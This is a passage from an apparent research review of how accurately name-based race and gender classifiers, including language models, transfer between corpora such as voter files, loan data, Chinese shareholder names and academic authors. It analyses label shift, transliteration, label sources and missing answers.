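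Drawing a national sample corrects the proportions of the groups but does not make the people in each group typical. They are still small-business owners who received a loan and chose to state their race, and Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) report in *STRATA* that only about a quarter of borrowers stated theirs. Filters that remove company names can also change the mix. Chalavadi and colleagues calculated that accepting only two-word names would have dropped 21 percent of their Asian borrowers and 20 percent of their Hispanic borrowers, but only 5 percent of their Black borrowers.

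The test may also favour Li's model somewhat. Its training data come from a file of 158 million voters, and borrowers can also be registered voters, so the data probably include some of the borrowers in the test.

The loan data have since become a less neutral test, because Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for the company aequum AI, included them in the training data of their classifier. About 96 percent of its training records still come from voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. A version that uses only names was 85.8 percent accurate on held-out voters, of whom 17 percent were Black, and 80.9 percent accurate on held-out borrowers, of whom 49 percent were Black. The accuracy of a version that also uses the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood fell from 88.5 to 87.6 percent. The smaller loss makes sense if neighbourhood data give the model information about the new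 mix of groups, as they do in BISG.

### Why ethnicolr's Florida score held up

Ethnicolr's F1 for Black people was nearly the same on Florida voters (0.55) and on Li's national sample of borrowers (0.552). This is a weak test of label shift because the Black share was also similar, at 14.5 percent and 13.0 percent. With the same recall and the same f, the formula predicts a fall in F1 of only about 0.01.

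The other groups' sizes and scores changed much more. The table compares ethnicolr's results in the two tests. The "expected" column shows the precision the formula gives if only the group's share changes.

| Group | Share of Florida test (%) | Share of loan sample (%) | Precision, Florida | Precision, expected | Precision, loans | Recall, Florida | Recall, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
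| Black | 14.5 | 13.0 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Hispanic | 9.3 | 19.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Asian | 2.3 | 6.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| White | 73.9 | 61.3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Hispanic and Asian people's larger share of the loan sample explains the whole gain in precision for those groups. The predicted precision for White people is too low, probably because the formula treats everyone who isn't White as a single group. Black people are the group ethnicolr misclassifies most often, and they make up a smaller share of non-White people in the loan sample than in Florida.

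Recall for Asian people should not have changed under label shift, but it rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Rethnicity, which was also trained on Florida voters, shows a similar rise, from 0.73 to 0.88. Asian borrowers must therefore have names that are easier to recognise than those of Asian voters in Florida. One possible reason is a different mix of nationalities, since Li notes that many Filipinos have names that look Hispanic. This is a guess, because neither data set includes national origin.

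Two small changes also cancel out in the F1 for Black people. Precision fell by 0.06 and recall rose by 0.04, so ethnicolr labelled slightly more people Black in the loan sample, both correctly and incorrectly.

A matching score is good evidence that ethnicolr's performance on Black names does not depend on anything peculiar to Florida, at least where the Black share is about 13 or 14 percent. It is weak evidence of how ethnicolr would perform in a city where half the people are Black. It also does not show that the transfer loss is zero, because Li did not train a baseline model on the loan data. Li's voter-trained model scored 0.642 using the same names, so ethnicolr was at least 0.09 below what a classifier could achieve on these borrowers. Its score in Florida may have been just as far below what was achievable there.

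### Registered voters and other residents

Race classifiers are usually trained on voter files, because a few southern states ask voters for their race and publish the answers. The racial makeup of voters differs from that of the surrounding population. Greengard and Gelman measure the difference for 2020 using the census, a government survey that asks people whether they are registered, and the voter files. The table gives each group's share in percent.

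| Population | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, all residents | 14.5 | 26.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| Florida, adults | 13.5 | 25.0 | 54.7 | 3.0 |
| Florida, registered voters (survey) | 14.1 | 19.0 | 63.6 | 2.8 |
| Florida, voter file | 13.9 | 18.0 | 63.1 | 2.1 |
| North Carolina, all residents | 20.2 | 10.7 | 60.5 | 3.3 |
| North Carolina, adults | 19.9 | 8.9 | 63.6 | 3.2 |
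| North Carolina, registered voters (survey) | 22.7 | 5.2 | 66.2 | 3.1 |
| North Carolina, voter file | 20.4 | 2.9 | 72.8 | 1.3 |

The Black share is almost the same in the voter files as among adults in both states, which is another reason why ethnicolr's score for Black people could hold up outside Florida. The Hispanic share is lower in the voter files than among adults, by more than a quarter in Florida and by two-thirds in North Carolina.

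Some of this difference is because only citizens can register, and not all of them do. In November 2024, 73.6 percent of adult citizens were registered, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). LAist reports that Census surveys have for years shown lower registration rates among Black, Asian and Latino citizens than among White citizens, with Asian Americans and Latinos among the lowest.

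The rest is a difference between the survey and the voter files in who is counted as registered. Greengard and Gelman list several causes. Voter files keep people who have moved away, and some survey respondents say they are registered when they are not. The survey and the states classify multiracial people differently, and some voters leave the race question blank. In the files that Chasalow and colleagues used, race was missing for 3.3 percent of voters in Florida and 9.0 percent in North Carolina. If a quarter of the North Carolina voters with missing race were Hispanic, the true Hispanic share of the file would be about 5 percent instead of 2.9, close to the survey's figure.

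A model trained on North Carolina's voters would therefore underestimate the chance that an adult resident is Hispanic. Suppose it gives a name a 20 percent chance of being Hispanic and an 80 percent chance of being White. To correct for the state's adult population, the user multiplies the first figure by 8.9 ÷ 2.9 and the second by 63.6 ÷ 72.8. After the two results are rescaled to add up to 100 percent, the chance that the person is Hispanic is 47 percent.

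Greengard and Gelman make the same kind of correction in the opposite direction. The census describes all residents, so to predict the race of voters they multiply each BISG probability by the registration rate of the racial group. This assumes that within a group, registration is unrelated to surname or place of residence. Noncitizen immigrants cannot register, so the assumption fails if their names differ from those of citizens in the same group. Correcting the shares would then give more weight to the Hispanic names already in the voter file but could not add the missing ones. Sood and Laohaprapanon similarly warned in 2018 that ethnicolr's test scores were probably too optimistic if unregistered people have systematically different names.

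Greengard and Gelman also propose a way to relax BISG's assumption about names and places. They adjust the BISG predictions for all registered voters in a state until they match two sets of totals: the number of voters in each racial group, from the survey, and the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter file. This reduced the average error in the size of groups from 10 to 4 percent in Florida and from 7 to 3 percent in North Carolina. For this test they resampled the voter files to match the survey's racial shares, as Li resampled the borrowers to match the nation's. The reported errors therefore don't include the error a user would add by starting from the wrong shares.

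## How names are written, labelled and sorted into categories

Two corpora can contain different records for the same person because the organisations that compile them may write names in a different order or alphabet, take gender or race labels from different sources, or use different categories. A classifier trained on one corpus can therefore lose accuracy on the other even if the people in both have the same naming habits and the same mix of groups.

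### Word order and spelling

In India, the position of the given name depends on the state, the religion and local custom. Vahini and colleagues give the example of someone who would be Jolly Abraham in one state and Abraham Jolly in another. A full name can also contain the names of relatives. The given name of Avul Pakir Jainulabdeen Abdul Kalam, a former president, is Abdul, but a program that treats the first word as the given name would look up Avul. Women's names sometimes include the father's name, so if Lakshmi, daughter of Ramesh, appears in a register as Ramesh Lakshmi, the same program would label her male.

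This is why Vahini and colleagues gave their classifiers the whole name. The classifier must then learn from the training names which positions matter, and what it learns may not hold in a corpus that orders names differently. This could account for some of the drop in performance on the electoral rolls. Reversing the word order of the test names and scoring the same model again would show how much it depends on position.

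American race classifiers expect the parts of a name in a fixed order, but the order differs between programs. Sood and Laohaprapanon's network takes the surname first, while Li's takes the given name first. Parasurama (2021), in *raceBERT*, trained a newer type of network on the same Florida voters and wrote George Smith as "george SMITH", using case to distinguish the given name from the surname. A user whose records hold the whole name in one column has to split it before using any of these programs. Splitting it wrongly turns Satoshi Nakamoto into "nakamoto SATOSHI", which presents a Japanese surname as a given name.

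The marathon study also had to split names, because the results from New York, Shanghai and Tokyo listed given names and surnames on a single line. Sebo and colleagues took the first word as the given name and swapped the two parts only when a service returned no answer. Chinese names normally begin with the surname. If the Shanghai names had been in that order, genderize.io and Gender API would have classified surnames and got about half of them wrong. Their error rates for Chinese runners were 26 and 28 percent, so most of these names probably reached the services with the given name first. For runners from Singapore, the error rates were 50 and 40 percent. Some of those errors may come from surnames being treated as given names, although the group could be as small as 20 people.

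Spacing and accents usually matter less. When VanHelene and colleagues separated two-part given names with a space, Gender API's accuracy on cancer-trial authors rose from 96.1 to 96.3 percent. The effect could be larger in a corpus with many such names, such as the Yahoo data of Hu and colleagues. The Social Security register deletes the spaces, so a model trained on it has no weights for letter sequences that include a space. Such a model would also take the final "a" of José María, a man's name, as strong evidence that the name is a woman's. Some of the transfer loss that Hu and colleagues attribute to language may therefore come from how the two corpora write names.

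Li's network can read only the 26 unaccented letters, the hyphen and the apostrophe, so a user has to change Muñoz to Munoz for it to read the whole name. Sood and Laohaprapanon's program discards letter pairs that occur fewer than three times in its training data. If "uñ" and "ño" are that rare in Florida's file, the program keeps only "Mu" and "oz" from Muñoz.

### Chinese names in Latin letters

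Chinese names lose a lot of information when converted to Latin letters. The standard system, Pinyin, records how a character sounds, and most databases leave out the tone, so many characters share a spelling. The given name Wei can be 伟 ("great"), which is common in men's names, or 薇, a character from the word for rose, which is common in women's.

Suppose 1,000 people have a Chinese name whose bearers are 95 percent male, and 600 people have another whose bearers are 95 percent female. A classifier given the names in Chinese characters can classify 95 percent of these people correctly. If both names are transliterated as Wei, 980 of the 1,600 bearers are men, and a classifier given only the transliterated name can be right for at most 61 percent. Santamaría and Mihaljević warned in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* that transliteration can exclude entire populations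 from reliable classification.

Men's and women's given names often share a Pinyin spelling. Sebo (2022), in *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender*, drew 20,000 given names at random from a database of 52,414 Pinyin names with gender labels. When Sebo removed the names listed for both men and women, only 9,077 were left. NamSor gave a wrong label or none for 53 percent of the full 20,000.

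In 2026, Pipal and colleagues ran a test using a dataset with the gender of about 30 million shareholders in Chinese companies, whose given names have 96,797 different Pinyin spellings. They drew 10,000 of the spellings that had at least ten bearers, in four equal groups based on the share of bearers who are women: more than 80 percent, 50 to 80 percent, 20 to 50 percent, and under 20 percent. Half of the names therefore belong mostly to women.

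The table's results are in percent. "Matches majority" is the share of labelled names that were given the gender of most of their bearers. "Right for bearers" is the expected accuracy for a person drawn from the bearers of a labelled name. "Best possible" is what a classifier that always chose the majority gender would score on the same names.

| Tool | Names labelled | Matches majority | Right for bearers | Best possible for bearers |
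|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| gender (American birth records) | 3.8 | 56.5 | 55.7 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 87.7 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (a small model run on a laptop) | 7.6 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 84.2 |

Genderize.io gave the wrong gender for 35.2 percent of the people whose names it labelled. Any classifier that sees only the Pinyin spelling would be wrong for at least 21.0 percent of them. Better data or a better model might eliminate the other 14.2 percentage points of error.

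The test cannot show how much of the unavoidable error comes from Pinyin, because some Chinese names are used by both men and women even when written in characters. Comparing the best possible accuracy from the characters with that from the Pinyin spellings, for the same people, would separate the two causes.

The language models were more accurate than Genderize.io partly because they labelled easier names. On the 2,308 names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labelled, Gemini matched the majority for 87.7 percent and Genderize.io for 80.9 percent. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, both scored 85.4 percent.

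Genderize.io, on the other hand, labelled 83.4 percent of the hardest names, those whose majority gender has a share below 60 percent, and 76.6 percent of those whose majority gender has a share above 80 percent. On the names above 80 percent, it matched the majority only 80.5 percent of the time, against 95.7 percent for Gemini, which labelled 36.8 percent of them. Many of Genderize.io's errors are therefore on names whose gender is fairly clear from the Pinyin spelling.

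Among the women's names (names that belong mostly to women) that Genderize.io labelled, it got 75.8 percent right with no country set and 80.6 percent right with the country set to China, which cut its coverage sharply, as described earlier. Pipal and colleagues infer that the worldwide data lean male for Chinese names. Their other figures suggest the opposite for this sample. Without the country setting, Genderize.io labelled about 4,450 names female and 3,480 male, but about 4,060 of those names were women's and 3,870 were men's. It was right for only about 65 percent of those men's names.

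### Where the labels come from

A test score measures agreement with the labels in the test corpus, and those labels can come from several sources. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) compares asking people, using administrative records, and inferring the label from the name. Asking people is the most valid method for categories that depend on how they see themselves, but it was not feasible for a dataset of that size. Administrative records can't be openly redistributed and are not consistently linked to publication data. The study therefore inferred gender and origin from names.

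Many name corpora record only the share of women among each name's bearers, and researchers label the name with the majority gender. *Sound symbolism in Japanese names* (2024) labelled 996 common Japanese names this way, using figures that a website had compiled from a telephone directory. A native Japanese linguist checked the labels and found them accurate overall, but was surprised by the majority gender of a couple of unisex names. A majority label does not show how evenly a name is split between men and women. In the Chinese sample, the majority share is below 60 percent for 1,496 of the 10,000 names, so the "correct" label is wrong for more than 40 percent of each name's bearers.

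In other corpora, coders look up each person online and assign the labels. The labels for the academic authors that Santamaría and Mihaljević tested came from institutional pages, biographies and photographs. Such labels record how someone appears to the coder. In a test by Pipal and colleagues, one coder looked up 300 political science authors and could not determine the race of 63. A second coder independently coded 75 of the authors and agreed with the first on 97.1 percent of gender labels and 86.7 percent of the race labels that could be coded. A race classifier that matched the second coder perfectly would therefore score only about 87 percent on those names when tested against the first.

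A test is partly circular if names helped to produce its labels. The gender labels that VanHelene and colleagues used for cancer-trial authors came from automatic matching of first names, web searches and discussion. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the automatic matching would get credit for any that the later checks missed. Sebo and colleagues chose marathon results because runners state their own gender when they enter. They point out that almost all earlier evaluations of gender tools had used labels assigned by other people.

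Labels can also come entirely from other classifiers. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations*, built a database of 743,176 links between scientists and their mentors, with gender and race inferred from names. They trained their gender classifier mostly on author names that two older programs had labelled, keeping only the 2.8 million names on which the programs agreed. This removes many wrong labels but also the difficult names, which makes the in-domain test easier. The F1 scores for men's and women's names were 0.961 and 0.975 on held-out names, and 0.813 and 0.915 on American birth records.

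Commercial voter files mix different kinds of labels. Li used a national voter file from the vendor L2. Where the file lacked a voter's self-reported race, Li used its ethnicity field, counting German or Irish as White, for example, and Chinese or Indian as Asian.

| Group | Voters | Race self-reported | Share self-reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7,722,316 | 575,210 | 7.4 |
| Hispanic | 23,758,058 | 493,213 | 2.1 |
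| White | 120,272,305 | 17,774,105 | 14.8 |
| Black | 6,681,001 | not separable | not separable |

L2 combines self-reported African American voters and those with an "African" ethnicity in one field, so Li's table counts all Black voters as self-reported. The Black group is also suspiciously small, at 4.2 percent of the file, about a third of the Black share of the population. Most states don't ask voters for their race, and in those states a Black voter with an English surname may have no label or may count as White.

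Vendors commonly infer ethnicity from names. If L2 did so, Li's network partly learned to copy another name classifier. The network is still useful. In a test on business borrowers who had stated their own race, it correctly identified 83.9 percent of the Asian borrowers, even though few of its Asian training labels were self-reported. But labels inferred from names tend to be wrong for people whose names are unusual for their group. A woman called Karen Ross who describes herself as Asian would be labelled White. Li's network made this kind of error on the borrowers, and no classifier that uses only the name could be expected to avoid it.

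Kozlowski and colleagues note that someone may report one race anonymously to the census and another on a mortgage application. They took their surname table from the census and their first-name table from mortgage applications, so combining the tables assumes that people report the same race in both settings.

### A survey of scholars who stated their own identity

In a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Lockhart, King and Munsch compared the output of name-based tools with the self-reported gender and race of 19,924 scholars. Pipal and colleagues summarise the main errors. The tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Chinese women had the highest error rates of any group, from 43 percent with the best tool to 76 percent with the worst. For race, the tools did worst on Black and Filipino scholars, many of whom have English or Spanish surnames.

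The gap between women's and men's error rates varies in size and direction across tools and populations, so a tool's gender bias on one corpus cannot be assumed to carry over to another. In the marathon results, where gender was also self-reported, Gender API mislabelled 12.1 percent of women and 4.7 percent of men when it was given no country, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 1.5 for Genderize.io and 1.1 for NamSor. The survey's result for Chinese women also differs from the Chinese name test, in which Genderize.io did better on women's names than on men's. The survey counts scholars, while the name test counts each spelling once and includes equal numbers of men's and women's names.

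Every tool in the survey misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents, since the tools' only labels are male and female. These errors hardly affect overall accuracy, because nonbinary respondents are 0.7 percent of the sample. A tool could mislabel all of them and still be 99.3 percent accurate.

Adding a third label doesn't solve this, since a person's name rarely shows that they are nonbinary. Ke and colleagues gave their gender classifier an "unknown" class, which they describe as an attempt to capture potentially nonbinary genders. But its training examples are names that the older programs could not assign to either gender. The class therefore describes the name rather than the person's gender, and most people with such a name are men or women. It also transferred worst of the three classes, with its F1 falling from 0.889 on held-out names to 0.504 on American birth records.

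Racial categories can fail in the same way. Parasurama kept the 45,673 American Indian and Alaska Native voters whom Sood and Laohaprapanon had removed from the Florida data, and gave them their own class. Parasurama's network correctly identified 1 percent of them, though its average F1 was 0.86. These voters make up 0.3 percent of the data, and few have a name distinctive enough to outweigh such a low starting probability.

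### Thirteen Wikipedia groups and four American ones

Sood and Laohaprapanon's Florida network has four categories. They also trained a network with thirteen categories on names from Wikipedia. A team led by Steven Skiena had earlier collected these names, which belong to famous people, and sorted them by a mixture of language, region and religion. Parasurama later trained a network on the same groups. For each group, the table gives the nearest American category and both thirteen-category networks' F1 scores on held-out Wikipedia names.

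| Wikipedia group | Names | F1, Sood and Laohaprapanon | F1, Parasurama | Nearest American category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 41,445 | 0.82 | 0.85 | White or Black |
| French | 12,293 | 0.64 | 0.69 | White or Black |
| Italian | 11,867 | 0.75 | 0.78 | White |
| Hispanic | 10,412 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Hispanic |
| Jewish | 10,239 | 0.47 | 0.55 | White |
| East European | 8,329 | 0.76 | 0.80 | White |
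| Indian subcontinent | 7,861 | 0.77 | 0.81 | Asian |
| Japanese | 7,334 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Asian |
| Muslim | 6,242 | 0.67 | 0.71 | none |
| East Asian | 5,497 | 0.82 | 0.86 | Asian |
| Nordic | 4,813 | 0.68 | 0.78 | White |
| Germanic | 3,869 | 0.46 | 0.55 | White |
| African | 3,672 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Black |

Some groups are easy to convert. Japanese and Indian names both become Asian, and only the distinction between them is lost. That distinction cannot be recovered later, so a researcher who needs to tell Japanese from Indian Americans cannot start from the four-category model.

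Three kinds of group cause more serious problems when converted to American categories. The Muslim group is defined by religion, so its members could be Asian, Black or White. The British and French groups contain names that many Black Americans also have, the French ones mainly through Haiti and Louisiana. The African group covers names from Africa, which few African Americans have. The Wikipedia model has no group except British for an African American called Dorothy Brown, so no rule that converts whole groups can make it identify her as Black.

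Merging categories also raises the score without improving the model. Sood and Laohaprapanon's Wikipedia model labelled 73 percent of names correctly. If half of its errors were confusions between two groups that both count as White, such as Germanic and Nordic, merging those groups would raise its accuracy to 86.5 percent. The four-category Florida model's 84 percent accuracy is therefore not evidence that it classifies names better than the Wikipedia model.

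In *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (2023), the commercial service NamSor was right more often about a researcher's continent of origin than about their country or ethnicity. It recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names, but hardly any from several Latin American countries. The categories are probably the problem here too, since people in many of those countries share the same Spanish names.

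Researchers also disagree about which category some groups belong in. The US census counts people of Middle Eastern origin as White. Pipal and colleagues treated a language model's answer of "Middle Eastern" as no label. Ke and colleagues counted Arab and Israeli names as Asian and Turkish names as White. A classifier that labels an Arab name White would be right under the census definition, wrong under Ke and colleagues' definition, and right or wrong under Pipal and colleagues' depending on how the person had answered.

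The effect of recoding answers that fall outside the four categories depends on the corpus. When Pipal and colleagues counted "Middle Eastern" answers as White for North Carolina voters, the models' conditional accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. But only 1.1 percent of Haiku's answers for voters fell outside the four categories, most of them "Middle Eastern", compared with 8.0 percent of its answers for the political science authors, who come from many countries.

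### Black names from outside the United States

The mentorship database is an example of a category mismatch that the in-domain test did not reveal. Ke and colleagues trained their race classifier on 720,000 names, 180,000 for each of four groups. Some came from the Wikipedia corpus and the others from a list of scientific authors whose ethnicity the program Ethnea had predicted. Ke and colleagues converted Ethnea's groups to the American ones, so that African became Black, Caribbean became Hispanic, and English became White.

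The classifier's F1 for Black people was 0.976 on held-out names, higher than for any other group, and 0.987 on the Wikipedia names. These scores show that it can recognise names from Africa. The published version, *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2022), gives the same scores and conversion table.

For the 2021 version, Ke and colleagues also ran a cross-dataset test. Most of the Black names in the training data came from outside the United States, so they suspected that the classifier would do poorly on African American names. They tested it on 340 names from the website of Black In Neuro, an organisation for Black neuroscientists. On average, the classifier gave these people a 19.5 percent probability of being Black, compared with the 25 percent they would get if each of the four groups were given an equal chance.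 It labelled many of them White.

Ke and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of African American names in the training data. The conversion table may be another cause. Ethnea sorts names by origin, so it would probably put an African American scientist called Williams or Johnson in its English group, which the table converts to White. Many African American names in the training data would then have the wrong label, and adding more authors labelled by Ethnea would reinforce the error. Names with self-reported race, such as those in the Florida voter file, would correct it.

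The test set is small, and scientists who list themselves on such a site may not be typical. Some may come from Africa or the Caribbean, so the average for African Americans alone could be lower than 19.5 percent. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between an F1 of 0.976 and a result worse than an uninformed guess.

Ke and colleagues then built a second classifier, which uses only surnames and was trained on US census data. It gave the Black In Neuro names an average probability of being Black of 30 percent, but on census surnames its F1 was only 0.53 for Black people and 0.52 for White people. They left users to choose the classifier that suits their purpose. The first classifier labelled 18,958 of the database's scientists as Black, or 2.4 percent. Anyone who uses that label to study Black scientists in the United States will mostly be studying people with African names,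 and will count many African Americans in the White comparison group.

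## Language models and voter-trained classifiers on the same people

Most of the losses in the previous sections come from the source corpus. Language models have no dedicated name corpus, so they might avoid these losses. In November 2026, Pipal and colleagues tested this by running language models and voter-trained classifiers on the same two sets of people.

### From voters to political scientists

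The first set consists of 17,998 North Carolina voters who stated their race when they registered: 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian. The second set consists of 300 political science authors from a pool of about 197,000 whom 27 journals cited between 2020 and 2024. A coder looked up the 300 authors' race online and placed 224 of them in one of the same four groups.

The classifiers rethnicity and ethnicolr were trained on Florida voter files, and pyethnicity, the package that contains Li's network, was trained on voter files from all 50 states. WRU implements BISG, and the table shows its results using surnames alone. All scores are conditional accuracies in percent.

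| Classifier | Voters, as sampled | Authors, as sampled | Voters, national shares | Authors, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rethnicity | 73.7 | 55.8 | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| pyethnicity | 78.5 | 71.0 | 83.4 | 78.3 |
| ethnicolr | 67.9 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| WRU, surname only | 63.5 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
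| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 94.3 |

In the samples as drawn, rethnicity is 17.9 points less accurate on authors than on voters and pyethnicity is 7.5 points less accurate, while ethnicolr is 6.7 points more accurate. None of the language models does worse on the authors.

Much of this comes from how Pipal and colleagues chose the people. Ethnicolr correctly labelled 95.1 percent of the White voters but only 37.0 percent of the Black voters, so its overall accuracy is low in a sample with as many Black as White voters. Weighting the same voters to match the national population raises its accuracy from 67.9 to 82.2 percent. If most of the cited authors are White, as seems likely, ethnicolr's apparent improvement comes largely from the different mix of groups.

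The author sample is unrepresentative in another way, because Pipal and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases. Of the 300 authors, 50 were people on whom WRU and an earlier language model had disagreed, and another 50 were people for whom WRU gave no group a probability above 50 percent. Such authors are much rarer in the full pool, so the researchers weighted each author by the number of people in the pool whom he or she represents. Reweighting raises every score, but WRU gains the most, 14.3 points, because the hard cases were selected partly by where WRU had failed. Haiku leads WRU by 9.2 points before reweighting and trails it by 0.3 points afterwards.

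The last two columns are a fairer comparison, though the authors' racial mix does not exactly match the nation's. Rethnicity scores 8.8 points lower on authors than on voters, and pyethnicity scores 5.1 points lower. Ethnicolr scores about the same on both groups, and the language models score between 4 and 14 points higher on authors.

Label shift alone cannot explain rethnicity's loss of accuracy. Among the voters, it did worst on White people, labelling 66.3 percent correctly, so no mix of the four groups could bring its accuracy below that figure. Its score on the authors is lower, even after reweighting. Pyethnicity did worst on Black voters, labelling 64.1 percent correctly, against 87.7 percent of White voters. If all the authors were Black or White, about 40 percent would have to be Black to produce its score of 78.3, which is hard to believe of cited political scientists. Both programs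 therefore seem to have been tested on names that they had not learned to classify from their voter files.

Three features of the test favour the language models or make the comparison less certain. Pipal and colleagues gave the language models the country of each author's institution, which the voter-trained programs cannot use. A coder assigned the authors' labels, whereas the voters reported their own. When the researchers stopped counting confusions between Asian and White or Hispanic and White as errors, rethnicity's score on the sampled authors rose from 55.8 to 79.5 percent, so more than half of its errors were between groups that a coder might also have found hard to tell apart. The sample has only 224 authors, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, from 68.3 to 79.9 for ethnicolr and from 64.7 to 76.8 for pyethnicity.

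The voter-trained programs label everybody, while WRU and Haiku each labelled about two-thirds of the authors. Total accuracy after reweighting is about 86 percent for Gemini, 83 for ethnicolr, 78 for pyethnicity, 74 for Qwen, 65 for WRU, 63 for Haiku and 62 for rethnicity. On this measure, Gemini is the only one of the three language models that beats ethnicolr, which dates from 2018.

Pyethnicity's score on the voters may be too high, because some of them were probably in its training data. According to its documentation, its name tables draw on a voter file that L2 compiled in 2022. If the network learned from the same file, it may have been trained on anyone in the sample who had registered in North Carolina by then, with the same self-reported race that the test treats as correct. For rethnicity and ethnicolr, North Carolina is a true cross-dataset test. Scoring pyethnicity only on people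 who registered after 2022 would remove the problem, but Pipal and colleagues ran that kind of check only for the language models.

Pyethnicity leads rethnicity by 13.0 points on the voters at national shares and by 16.7 points on the reweighted authors. The larger lead on the authors is some reassurance that Pyethnicity's advantage doesn't come mainly from memorized voters, since few of the authors are likely to be in an American voter file.

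Overlap of this kind can also occur within one corpus. Developers often balance a corpus by repeating records from small groups, and if they do this before splitting it, copies of one voter can end up in both the training and test sets. Ethnicolr's model page reports such overlap in its older models. For the newer models, the developers split the voters first and balanced them afterwards. One of the newer models was trained on North Carolina data, so that state's voters would no longer be an outside corpus for it.

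### Names left without a label

Haiku scored 89.3 percent on the voters, the highest in its column, but it labelled only 50.5 percent of them. It refused to classify about a fifth of the names and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. It labelled 82 percent of Hispanic voters, 71 percent of Asian voters, 32 percent of White voters and 25 percent of Black voters. As a result, Hispanic voters make up 45 percent of the people it labelled, compared with 28 percent of the sample.

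The table compares Haiku with pyethnicity on different subsets of the voters, in percent correct.

| Voters | Haiku | pyethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| All 17,998, with missing labels counted as errors | 45.1 | 78.5 |
| The 9,088 whom Haiku labelled | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| The 8,910 whom Haiku left unlabelled | no labels | 66.6 |
| The 9,088 of whom pyethnicity was most confident | not compared | 94.1 |

Haiku's lead over pyethnicity disappears when both are scored on the same people. For the last row, Pipal and colleagues ranked voters by the probability pyethnicity gave to each voter's most likely group and kept as many as Haiku had labelled. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can raise its conditional accuracy this way. WRU with addresses, which was not trained on North Carolina's voters, reached 88.4 percent under the same rule, less than a percentage point below Haiku.

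A researcher might hope to use Haiku where it gives an answer and pyethnicity for everyone else. If Haiku had left voters unlabelled at random, pyethnicity would be 78.5 percent accurate on them, and the combination would reach:

45.1 + 0.495 × 78.5 ≈ 84 percent

But Haiku tended to skip names that are also hard for pyethnicity. Pyethnicity's accuracy on the skipped voters was only 66.6 percent, so the combination reached 78.1 percent, slightly less than pyethnicity alone. The two programs also often fail on the same names. Haiku labelled 23 percent of the voters pyethnicity got wrong, and was right about only 11 percent of those it labelled.

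Haiku leaves many Black voters unlabelled. When it does label a voter Black, it is right 95.8 percent of the time, the highest precision of any tool in the study. Its F1 score for Black voters is 0.79 among the voters it labelled, but 0.29 when unlabelled Black voters are counted as missed.

Coverage depends on the request as well as on the names. In a test on 2,000 voters, Haiku labelled 9.9 percent when given only the first name, 28.8 percent with only the surname and 53.8 percent with both. Adding the voter's county slightly improved Gemini's accuracy but reduced Haiku's coverage to 31.1 percent. Pipal and colleagues suggest that including a county makes the request look more like a question about an identifiable person. When they asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race, Haiku labelled 1 percent of 200 voters. When they explained that the labels were for research, it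 labelled 82 percent, but its conditional accuracy fell from 80 to 61 percent.

The main request also described every person as an academic author, even the North Carolina voters. That description might reasonably lead a model to raise the probability that someone is White or Asian, so models might have identified more of the Black voters with different wording.

Coverage changed from one population to the other as much as accuracy did. Haiku labelled half of the voters and 68 percent of the sampled authors, while Qwen's coverage fell from 96 to 77 percent. Coverage on voters is therefore a poor predictor of coverage in another corpus. Missing labels can also distort estimates based on the remaining ones, even when those are accurate.

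### The same models in four states

Dasanaike's paper of October 2026 compares 35 language models on voters from Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. The prompt gave each voter's full name and county, described the model as an expert in American names, and offered five categories but no "Unknown" option. With this prompt, models almost never refused. At most 27 of 2,000 answers from any model in any state fell outside the categories, and Dasanaike counted these as errors.

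Each state's sample has 500 voters from each of the four main groups, so differences in group shares cannot affect the comparison between states. The table gives the percent accuracy of two versions of BISG and a few of the language models.

| Method | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname and county | 67.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
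| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 57.5 |

All 35 models did worse in South Carolina than in Florida or North Carolina. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 6.2 points lower in South Carolina than in Florida, and BISG with first and middle names scored 7.3 points lower. Since very different methods show similar drops, the South Carolina names are probably harder for any classifier. Without a baseline trained on South Carolina's own voters, the transfer loss is unknown.

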